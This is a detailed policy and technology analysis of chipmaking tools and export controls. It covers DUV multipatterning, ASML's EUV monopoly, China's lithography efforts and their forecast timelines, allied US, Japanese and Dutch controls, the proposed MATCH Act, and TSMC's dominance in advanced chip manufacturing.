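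TSMC used DUV machines for processes as recent as 7 nanometres, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, and in theory multipatterning can reach 5 nanometres. But every extra exposure requires another round of coating, printing, developing, etching and cleaning. ASML's best immersion machines print 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, so they can print a layer that needs four exposures on about 82 wafers an hour.

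The exposures also have to line up. The same machines keep the misalignment between layers, called overlay, to 2.5 nanometres, which is more than a tenth of the width of a 21-nanometre line. Small losses at each step also compound. If a chip needs 30 extra patterning steps and each step leaves 99 per cent of chips intact, 74 per cent survive all 30 (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). At 98 per cent per step, only 55 per cent survive.

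ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July 2026 that memory makers were replacing multipatterning with cheaper single-exposure EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. SMIC, China's largest foundry, cannot make that switch, and American Affairs describes its yields on overstretched DUV machines as often low and inconsistent. Multipatterning can therefore substitute for EUV, but it is expensive and works less well with each node. Because it relies on immersion DUV machines, they are also a worthwhile target for controls.

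### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

Canon and Nikon of Japan also tried to develop EUV lithography. Low and colleagues argue that, unlike ASML, neither managed to build a machine that printed wafers reliably enough to be profitable for both its maker and its customers.

Bringing EUV lithography into commercial production took more than two decades. A consortium called EUV LLC began commercial development in 1997, and ASML joined it two years later. ASML had a first working prototype in 2001 and shipped demonstration machines to researchers from 2006. It shipped its first model for high-volume production in 2017, and Samsung and TSMC began using EUV for commercial chips in 2019. ASML hit dead ends along the way, such as trying to make the plasma from liquid xenon before it turned to tin. It spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years.

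Few companies could have funded EUV development for so long without sales. ASML could because Intel, Samsung and TSMC, its main future customers, invested in the company. TSMC's engineers also worked so closely with ASML's that the TSMC director responsible for EUV called them "one team".

A rival would also have to build a second supply chain. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. The mirrors take months to make and come from Carl Zeiss SMT, a subsidiary of the German optics company Zeiss. ASML owns 24.9 per cent of Carl Zeiss SMT and is the only customer for its EUV optics. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers to sell EUV components to other firms, so a rival couldn't buy the same parts however much it offered.

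### How American parts give Washington a hold on ASML

The light source comes from San Diego, where the American company Cymer developed it. ASML bought Cymer in 2013, but the factory is still under American jurisdiction, so BIS could require a licence for every light source shipped to the Netherlands.

The de minimis and foreign direct product rules can also bring the finished machine under American export controls. To avoid this, ASML would have to replace the machine's American parts, including a light source that took many years to reach the power needed for production.

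Cutting off ASML's supply of light sources would badly hurt the United States, because ASML could then not build EUV machines for anyone, including Intel and the foundries that make chips for Nvidia. Washington has therefore preferred to work through the Dutch government, whose licence ASML also needs.

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China. The Dutch government blocked the sale of one in 2019, three years before the broad US chip controls of October 2022. ASML has told Reuters that no customer in China has ever bought an EUV system.

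Because the refusal came so early, China had no complete EUV machine to study. But it imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and although Dutch licensing now restricts many models, Chinese engineers can take apart the ones already in the country.

### China's progress, stage by stage

Reports about Chinese lithography often use "mass production" to mean that a company has started building machines. The effect of export controls depends on whether a fab uses those machines to make large numbers of chips that it can sell. ASML's EUV machines reached that stage 13 years after the company shipped its first demonstration machines. The table separates the stages.

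| Stage | ASML's EUV | China's EUV | China's immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 2001 | 2025, produces light but no chips | In tests at SMIC from September 2025 |
| Machines shipped to users | 2006 (demonstration), 2017 (high-volume) | None reported | About five planned for 2026 |
| Volume production of chips | 2019 | None reported | None reported |

China's EUV prototype is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team including former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. Recruits from ASML received identity cards in false names. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, because the team failed to match ASML's compact design and made the machine much bigger to raise its power. The state runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the firms and institutes involved.

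By December 2025 the machine was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. Its weakest point is the optics, because China can't buy Zeiss mirrors and Chinese research institutes have not matched them. The team has salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to two of Reuters' sources. Around 100 recent graduates take components apart and earn bonuses for putting them back together. These methods can produce one machine for research, but not enough machines to equip an industry.

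The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In either case, these would be the first chips from a test machine, and volume production would come later.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a separate EUV light source. Staff at the exhibition said that 90 per cent of it was Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away. The company's website lists a source of more than 15 watts, but EconoTimes could not confirm that this was the model on display. If wafer output were proportional to power, 15 watts would be enough to print 7 or 8 wafers an hour, compared with 125 for ASML's 2018 source. This comparison is uncertain because Langdao does not state where in the system it measured the light.

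*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who said such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Another South Korean academic, Kim Hyung-joon, noted that state-backed projects have to show results and can attract funding by publicising prototypes. These motives don't cast doubt on the light source's existence, but they are reasons to give more weight to machines in fabs than to those at exhibitions.

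Other Chinese groups report stronger sources. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different design, according to Tom's Hardware. A group led by Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 per cent. These are laboratory results for the light source alone. A scanner also needs optics, a vacuum system, and stages that move the mask and wafer with nanometre precision, and all of these parts must work together for months.

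### The immersion machines reported in July 2026

China is further along with DUV. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then cited a single anonymous source who identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

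Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders. It has absorbed teams from the Huawei-linked start-up Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company. Its first customers are the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The Straits Times reported that deliveries were due later in the year, but a day later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five machines had already arrived.

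ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027. Aishengna's five machines would be about 4 per cent of ASML's 2026 shipments. If both companies met their plans for 2027, Aishengna's 20 would be about 12 per cent of ASML's 169.

China is probably further behind than its number of machines suggests, because nobody has published their speed or overlay. The tool SMIC has been testing reportedly prints 28-nanometre chips in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres through multipatterning. The Financial Times compared it with the NXT:1950i, a machine ASML introduced in about 2008. Multipatterning depends heavily on overlay, so a machine that works well at 28 nanometres may still ruin most chips at 7. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase also distinguished building a handful of tools from running thousands of wafers through them reliably.

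SMEE's record is a reason for caution. The company was founded in 2002 to make DUV machines. It built a 90-nanometre prototype in 2011, but according to Low and colleagues, the machine has never sold commercially. In December 2023 one of SMEE's shareholders announced a 28-nanometre machine online, then promptly deleted the post. Chinese fabs preferred to buy from ASML because a poor lithography machine spoils wafers that have already been through many expensive steps.

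Tom's Hardware reports that since the end of 2025, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. This requirement gives Aishengna the customers that SMEE never had. Engineers need those customers to run real wafers through the machines so that they can find and fix faults.

### A forecast from ASML's history

Low and colleagues published their forecast with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, in June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna. They expect Chinese immersion machines to be making 7-nanometre chips at large commercial scale by the mid-2030s, and Chinese EUV machines to be making 5-nanometre chips at the same scale by the late 2030s.

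The method is simple. They pick a point that China has already reached, find when ASML or the world industry was at the same point, and count the years from there to the milestone:

forecast year = year China reached the point + years the rest of the path took elsewhere

They apply it twice, first from the beginning of an industry's effort and then from the best machine China has now.

| Milestone | Starting point in China | Years taken elsewhere | Forecast |
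|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 30 (1988–2018) | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | SMEE's first krypton fluoride machine, 2011 | 27 (1991–2018) | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 8 (2007–2015) | 2033 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 11 (2007–2018) | 2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Industrial plan with an EUV goal, 2015 | 23 (1997–2020) | 2038 |
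| EUV, 5 nm | Start of a serious effort, 2021 | 23 (1997–2020) | 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 12 (2008–2020) | 2037 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 14 (2006–2020) | 2039 |

Krypton fluoride machines are an older type of DUV tool. Most of the DUV counts end in 2018, when TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips with immersion machines, but the eight-year count ends in 2015, when ASML introduced a machine capable of making them. The EUV counts end in 2020, when TSMC made its first 5-nanometre chips.

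The results are fairly close, but they are not independent, because nearly all of them rest on the history of one company. They also depend on judgements about which machines are comparable. Low and colleagues place Yuliangsheng's prototype level with ASML in 2007. In September 2026 an analyst at the bank UBS placed China's lithography "at a similar stage to ASML in 2004", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. Counting from 2004 would add three years to the forecasts based on Yuliangsheng's prototype.

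Another problem with the DUV estimates is that ASML's customers spent the years from 2007 to 2018 working through several larger nodes and inventing the 7-nanometre process, rather than just waiting for a machine that could make 7-nanometre chips. SMIC already runs such a process on ASML machines, so a Chinese toolmaker has a known target and a customer that wants to reach it. The estimate of the mid-2030s could therefore be too late.

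Low and colleagues give several reasons why China might go faster. China knows which approaches failed, it has hired engineers from ASML and hacked the company's computers, and a state fund with about $48 billion to invest has named lithography as a priority. Increasingly capable AI could help with software and simulation, though engineers would still have to test materials and machines physically.

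Other differences suggest that China will progress more slowly than ASML did. ASML could work with world-leading suppliers and the most advanced chipmakers, while China's suppliers and fabs have less experience. Export controls on other chipmaking tools also make it harder for Chinese fabs to test a lithography machine at advanced nodes. China is weak in photoresist too, and its companies hold less than 1 per cent of the market for the kind used in immersion machines (James, 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*). A Chinese scanner that relied on Japanese photoresist would leave China exposed to export controls like those Japan imposed on South Korea in 2019.

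These factors are too uncertain to convert into a number of years. The lack of suitable optics is a good reason to keep the estimate for EUV close to the late 2030s. Immersion DUV seems more likely than EUV to arrive earlier than estimated.

### How far the July report counts against the forecast

The July report weakens the forecast only slightly. Low and colleagues already knew that Yuliangsheng hoped to start mass production in 2027, and they expected the resulting machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which they date to 2009. ASML's 7-nanometre-capable model came six years after the NXT:1950i, and TSMC's 7-nanometre production came nine years after it. If Aishengna's machines reach the NXT:1950i's level in 2026 instead, the same intervals give 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than before.

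A larger revision would need evidence from inside the fabs. Tom's Hardware suggests watching for production wafers made on an Aishengna machine, with published speed and yield, for deliveries close to the 20 planned for 2027, and for a first wafer from the Shenzhen prototype before 2028. Sales alone will be weaker evidence than before, because fabs required to buy Chinese equipment may buy machines they hardly use.

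Several forecasts that seem to contradict Low and colleagues are about earlier stages of development. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools. ASML's own EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so even if Patel is right, China could still be years from using EUV at scale in 2030. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies may produce immersion machines in large numbers within two to five years. Fabs could use those machines to make 28-nanometre chips well before they could use them to make 7-nanometre chips economically.

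Even the machines now in production use some critical parts from Japan, although most of their components are Chinese. If Japan stopped exporting those parts, Aishengna would have to replace them before it could build 20 machines a year. The United States would need Japan's cooperation to impose that restriction, because pressing the Netherlands alone wouldn't stop Japanese exports.

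## Chipmaking tools and the problem of getting allies to agree

Lithography is only one of the processes in a fab, and in most of the others no company dominates as ASML does. The leading makers of etching, deposition and inspection tools are in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The three countries could together deny a Chinese chipmaker most of the advanced equipment it needs, but if only one of them restricts sales, the chipmaker can often buy from companies in another. Since 2022 the United States has tried to get Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the same tools for the same customers, and in December 2026 Congress was considering a law intended to make them do so.

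### What the tools do and who makes them

Deposition tools add thin films to the wafer, usually by exposing it to gases that react and leave a solid behind. For the thinnest films, the tool alternates between two gases, and each cycle adds at most about one layer of atoms.

Etching tools remove material that the photoresist does not protect. Radio waves turn a gas into plasma, and an electric field drives the charged particles straight down, so they cut trenches with vertical walls. For modern flash memory, the tools have to cut narrow holes through more than a hundred layers.

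Inspection tools search the wafer for defects, while measurement tools check the thickness of films, the width of lines and the alignment of each layer with the one below. Engineers use the results to correct the process before it ruins more wafers.

| Tool | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron | No leading maker |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric | ASM International |
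| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials | Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec | ASML |
| Photoresist coating and developing | No leading maker | Tokyo Electron, Screen | No leading maker |
| Lithography | No leading maker | Nikon, Canon | ASML |

KLA has more than half of the market for inspection and measurement tools, so the United States can do a lot of damage to Chinese chipmakers in that area without its allies. In etching, Lam Research competes directly with Tokyo Electron, and a ban by the United States alone would mainly send customers to Japan. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC also sell etching and deposition tools, but China is much weaker in inspection and lithography.

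These tools also determine how well a fab can manage without EUV. A Chinese fab making 7-nanometre chips on immersion machines relies on multipatterning, so it needs more of these tools than a fab that uses EUV.

### The American rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued the first broad US controls on chipmaking equipment for China. Before then, Washington had mainly restricted sales to particular companies such as SMIC. The new rule applied to any factory in China that made chips beyond one of these thresholds:

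- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors (which rise above the surface of the silicon)
- DRAM, the main working memory in computers, at 18 nanometres or below
- flash memory with 128 layers or more

An exporter needed a licence to send such a factory anything covered by US export regulations, even a spare valve. BIS reviewed applications for Chinese-owned factories under a presumption of denial and those for foreign-owned factories case by case. Exporters also needed a licence to send a few advanced deposition tools anywhere in China.

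The rule also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese fab make chips, even if the equipment was entirely foreign. Within days, Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from the flash memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out which fabs the rule covered, though its Dutch engineers could continue.

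Finally, exporters needed a licence for items that a Chinese company would use to develop or make chipmaking equipment. This requirement was meant to stop China from using American parts to build replacements for the tools it could no longer buy.

### What Japan and the Netherlands added

Against Khan's advice, the United States acted before its allies agreed to do the same. American toolmakers complained that their customers would switch to foreign suppliers.

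The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan then added 23 types of equipment to its control list from 23 July 2023, including tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and lithography. Exporters needed an individual licence for most destinations, including China, although the rule did not name it. Terms were easier for 42 friendly countries and territories.

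The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023. It covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines, along with some deposition tools of the kind ASM International makes. It left out two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which fabs can also use for multipatterning.

BIS closed part of that gap itself in October 2023. It removed the de minimis threshold for the two older machines when bound for advanced Chinese fabs, so any controlled American content could bring a Dutch machine under US rules. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024 and extended its controls to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

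In December 2024 BIS added 24 types of tools and 140 organisations to its controls. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the United States has not substantively updated its chip controls since then.

### Where the lists differed and what China bought

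Each country still runs its controls separately, as the research firm TrendForce notes. The American rules depend heavily on the customer and what its factory makes, while the Japanese and Dutch rules depend mainly on the tool's specifications. A Japanese company could therefore sell a tool that isn't on Japan's list to a Chinese fab that American companies would need a licence to supply.

The delay between the rules also mattered. Japan's controls took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch controls 329 days after. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, and stayed close to half for much of 2024. Part of that increase came from older orders that ASML had been unable to fill because other customers were ahead in the queue.

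A bipartisan investigation by the House of Representatives' select committee on China, published in October 2025, found that Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five largest toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron and ASML). That was 39 per cent of the five companies' sales. It was also 66 per cent more than Chinese companies bought in 2022, which implies about $23 billion that year.

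Differences between the national lists explain only part of this growth. Three of the five companies are American, and many of their Chinese customers were building factories for older kinds of chips that none of the governments had restricted. Chinese companies also bought early because they expected tighter rules.

The clearest gap was in immersion lithography. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. The IO+ article reports that Chinese fabs have more than 300 DUV machines. Chinese engineers have used such machines to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

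A company can also buy a tool for an old factory and move it to an advanced one. Exporters may find it hard to tell in advance whether a buyer will do this, because many tools work at several nodes. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that American lawmakers want to control sales to whole companies and their affiliates for this reason.

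### Why servicing and components matter

A ban on new machines limits how fast China can add capacity, but it doesn't affect the machines already there. Those machines need spare parts, software updates and frequent adjustment. If a fab has 20 immersion machines that each run 90 per cent of the time, its output equals that of 18 machines running constantly. If poor maintenance cuts the running time to 60 per cent, the output falls by a third, to that of 12 machines.

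Badly adjusted machines also spoil wafers, especially in multipatterning.

"Servicing" can cover much more than repairs. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines it to include installation, remote diagnosis, software updates, staff training and advice on adjusting the process. Advice may be the hardest of these to replace. A Chinese company can copy a worn part, but it lacks the experience of a toolmaker's engineers, who have seen the same fault in many other fabs.

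Components became a target because Chinese toolmakers still buy many of them abroad. If the United States and its allies block finished tools but keep selling the parts, they give Chinese toolmakers a protected market and the means to supply it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the MATCH Act from June, tells officials to consider controls on several parts:

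- electrostatic chucks, which use electric charge to hold the wafer in place
- radio frequency generators, which power the plasma in etching and deposition tools
- impedance matching networks, which stop that power from reflecting back to the generator
- light sources, lasers and optics for lithography

Parts for chipmaking tools are harder to control than a lithography machine because some are small, have other industrial uses and come from many suppliers. But banning exports of these parts to China could hold back Chinese toolmakers for years, whereas banning only finished tools helps those toolmakers win customers.

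### How the MATCH Act would work

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. On 8 December the House and Senate released separate drafts of the 2027 defence bill with identical text for the act (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister heads to Washington as MATCH Act joins US defence bill*). The drafts also include two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

As of 9 December 2026 neither chamber had voted. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote that week. Both chambers would then have to pass the same bill and send it to the president. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, put the act's chances of passing at more than 90 per cent, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma* (2026).

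Congress has changed the act several times:

| Provision | Senate bill, April | House amendment, June | Defence bill drafts, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US rules | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Servicing in China | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence |
| Foreign-owned factories in China | Existing ones exempt | Existing ones exempt | Exempt |
| Expiry | None | Five years | Five years |

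The act starts with a list of tools that China cannot replace. The Senate's April bill included a tool if China and other "countries of concern" could not make enough of it to meet 75 per cent of their own demand, at a quality that chipmakers elsewhere would accept. If China needed 45 immersion machines a year, roughly the rate at which it imported DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, its own companies would have to make 34 to reach that threshold. Aishengna plans about 20 for 2027. The bill also listed immersion machines by name, so they would have stayed under control even if Chinese output had passed the threshold.

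The June amendment dropped the percentage and left officials to decide how to judge Chinese production. That lets them respond to new evidence, but it also gives toolmakers more to lobby about.

The April bill also covered every facility run by five Chinese companies: Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The same restrictions applied to Chinese toolmakers.

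The act would give allies 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. If it became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027. The Netherlands took more than twice that long to follow the October 2022 rule, even though it had a shorter list of equipment to control.

The earlier versions accept any allied policy with "the same practical effect" as American law, even if the wording differs. Both allow one short extension for governments already taking concrete steps.

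If an ally did not comply by the deadline, the United States would apply its own rules to that country's tools. The June amendment lists several ways to do this. BIS could end the exemptions it gave allies, claim authority over tools with any controlled American content, or forbid toolmakers to use American components in machines for China. The last would be especially powerful against ASML because its EUV light sources come from San Diego.

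BIS would also write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain the rules and the penalties for breaking them. It could lift the American controls if the ally later adopted its own, but would have to reimpose them if the ally then weakened its controls.

The December drafts require a licence for servicing equipment at Chinese chip factories. Under the April bill, officials would have refused those licences, which amounted to a ban on servicing. Tom's Hardware reported later that month that a revised version had dropped the presumption of refusal.

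The effect of this clause now depends on the officials who review the applications. An administration that wanted good relations with Beijing could approve most of them, as officials did before Khan's 2021 report, while a stricter one could stop servicing by denying them, without a new law.

The act exempts factories in China that belong to non-Chinese companies. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, and TSMC has a fab in Nanjing. Cutting off these factories would hurt companies that the United States depends on. In the earlier versions, the exemption applies only to factories that exist when the act becomes law and remain foreign-owned, so a Chinese company could not buy one to get its tools.

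The act would lapse after five years, at about the end of 2031. Low and colleagues forecast that China will have its own immersion machines in the mid-2030s. If they are right, Congress would have to decide whether to renew the act while China still needed foreign machines. The Commerce Department could also keep restrictions in place under its ordinary powers.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the December text is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today.

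### The case for forcing the allies' hand

Supporters say the act would close the gaps China has used since 2022. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that a deadline would bring allies' rules into line with US rules. The act's sponsors also want to protect American toolmakers, which lose sales when foreign competitors can supply customers that American firms cannot.

Dutch restrictions in 2019, 2023 and 2024 all followed American pressure or American rules, which gives this argument some support. But the allies acted without a law like the MATCH Act. The supporters' best argument is the delay, since almost two years passed between the first American rule and the Dutch controls on the NXT:1980i, and China bought machines throughout.

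John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, also rejects the idea that continued sales protect ASML's market. He told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push the company out.

### Objections in The Hague and Brussels

The Dutch government formally rejected the act in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The government objects to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export from the Netherlands. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary because the two countries already have rules and agreements, ABC News reports in *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said allies must agree on controls rather than have them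 imposed.

Sjoerdsma went to Washington on 9 December to lobby Congress. He said that the compromises did not go far enough and that the Dutch cabinet was not negotiating with Congress. If the act passes, his government plans to lobby against its implementation.

Sebastian Reyn, ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, told Dutch members of parliament that the Trump administration would have to decide how to carry out the Match Act (Nieuws.nl, *ASML en de Match Act*, 2026). He also noted that the act itself calls for consultation with partners.

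The objection is partly about principle, but it also has practical consequences. The United States needs Dutch and Japanese officials to inspect shipments, investigate front companies and share information. Governments that resent a rule may cooperate less willingly. The same legal claim could also encourage toolmakers to remove American parts from their machines.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese substitutes?

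Stan reports that ASML told Dutch members of parliament the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. Its former chief executive Peter Wennink had argued in early 2023 that China would develop its own machines if it could not buy them. Other critics warn that if ASML stops maintaining its machines in China, Chinese companies may dismantle, modify and copy them.

Foreign competition has held back Chinese toolmakers such as SMEE. A ban would remove that competition and give them customers, revenue and experience.

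While ASML was still selling immersion machines in China, the country was already requiring fabs to buy Chinese equipment, and its engineers were taking ASML's machines apart. A ban would therefore add less to China's effort to build its own chipmaking tools than it would have in 2019, and it would slow Chinese fabs immediately. But if Japan and the Netherlands kept supplying parts to Chinese toolmakers, a ban on finished machines could help those companies more than it hurt them.

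### China's position and the risk of retaliation

China opposes the act as an abuse of export controls. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that in July 2026 Beijing called the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill a threat to global supply chains. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, argues that the United States wants to dictate its allies' policies because it has no monopoly on chipmaking tools. The United States does lack such a monopoly, which is also why American officials want the allies to take part.

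On 7 April 2026, China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial. IO+ reports that Chinese decrees adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then face American penalties for servicing a machine in China and Chinese penalties for refusing to.

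Beijing could also restrict exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States. That would spread the costs well beyond the toolmakers.

### The sales at stake

ABC News reports that Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated the act could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, or 15 to 21 per cent of the company's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. That range is consistent with IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), which puts Chinese customers at about a fifth of ASML's revenue. *Het Financieele Dagblad*'s estimate of up to $9 billion would be about a quarter of 2025 sales and is better read as an upper limit.

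ASML would probably lose much less than these figures suggest. Morningstar expects it to sell most of the machines to customers elsewhere, who want more than it can build. But ASML could not redirect its servicing work in China, which earns it an estimated $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

American toolmakers have more revenue in China than ASML does. *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an anonymous website about the act, puts the 2025 revenue at risk for the three big American toolmakers at about $19 billion. That is nearly all their sales in China, including tools for older chips and for foreign-owned factories, so the amount actually at risk must be smaller. The American companies already face many of the restrictions that the act would extend to their competitors. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could lose Chinese sales too, and Tokyo Electron would lose the advantage of selling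 where Lam Research cannot.

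## TSMC, Taiwan and the manufacture of advanced chips

ASML and the other toolmakers sell to many companies, but outside China only TSMC, Samsung and Intel use their machines to make the most advanced logic chips at commercial scale. TSMC is by far the largest foundry, with sales of $122.54 billion in 2025, or 69.9 per cent of the world total, while Samsung came second with $12.63 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 TSMC's share was 75 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026).

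### Why one company pulled ahead

Building an advanced logic fab and running it for ten years costs $30 billion to $40 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021). Most of the money goes on the building and machines, so the cost of each chip depends heavily on how full the fab is. If a $20 billion fab processes 50,000 wafers a month and its owner spreads the investment over five years, it adds about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer. At half that volume, it adds about $13,300.

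Few companies sell enough of their own chips to fill such a factory. A foundry can fill one with orders from many designers, who can share their designs without helping a competitor because the foundry sells no chips of its own. Taiwanese firms pioneered this business in the late 1980s and 1990s with government help. Tax credits once covered up to 35 per cent of a fab's capital costs.

Rising costs then drove competitors out. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) notes that UMC of Taiwan and GlobalFoundries of the United States chose not to invest in the leading edge. The five largest foundries each spent an average of $3 billion a year on factories and equipment between 2015 and 2019. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to a sample company analysis in *FinanceHarness* (2026), a paper on automated financial research. That is about five times the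 2025 revenue of Samsung's foundry business.

### Yield and learning from volume

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A speck of dust or a flaw in a film can ruin a chip, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the yield:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The table compares a phone chip of 1 square centimetre with an AI chip of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest a lithography machine can print in one piece. About 65 of the large chips fit on a wafer. The defect densities are illustrative.

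| Defects per cm² | Phone chip yield | AI chip yield | Working AI chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 29 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 |

Real yields for large chips are usually better than this. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves other parts of the wafer clean, and designers add spare circuits so they can switch off a faulty part and still sell the chip.

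Cutting defects from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimeter more than doubles the output of working AI chips without any new machines. Engineers find the causes of defects by studying wafers they have already processed, so a foundry with more orders usually learns faster. Its working chips then cost less, which brings in more orders. A competitor with the same machines but fewer customers can remain behind for years.

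### Where the 92 per cent figure comes from

The claim that Taiwan makes 92 per cent of the most advanced chips comes from a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. A chart in the report shows that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for making logic chips below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8 per cent. The fabs that made these chips were then so new that they accounted for only 2 per cent of all chipmaking capacity.

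The association's next report, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), put Taiwan's share at 69 per cent in 2022 and South Korea's at 31 per cent. Intel had no share because its newest process, Intel 7, still counted as 10 nanometres, as Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* explains. TrendForce's own estimates appear in Taipei Times reports from 2023 and 2024 and in SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025).

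| Year | Chips counted | Taiwan | United States | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Logic below 10 nm | 92% | 0% | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| 2022 | Logic below 10 nm | 69% | 0% | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| 2023 | 7 nm and finer | 80% | not given | TrendForce |
| 2026 (forecast in 2023) | 7 nm and finer | 66% | not given | TrendForce |
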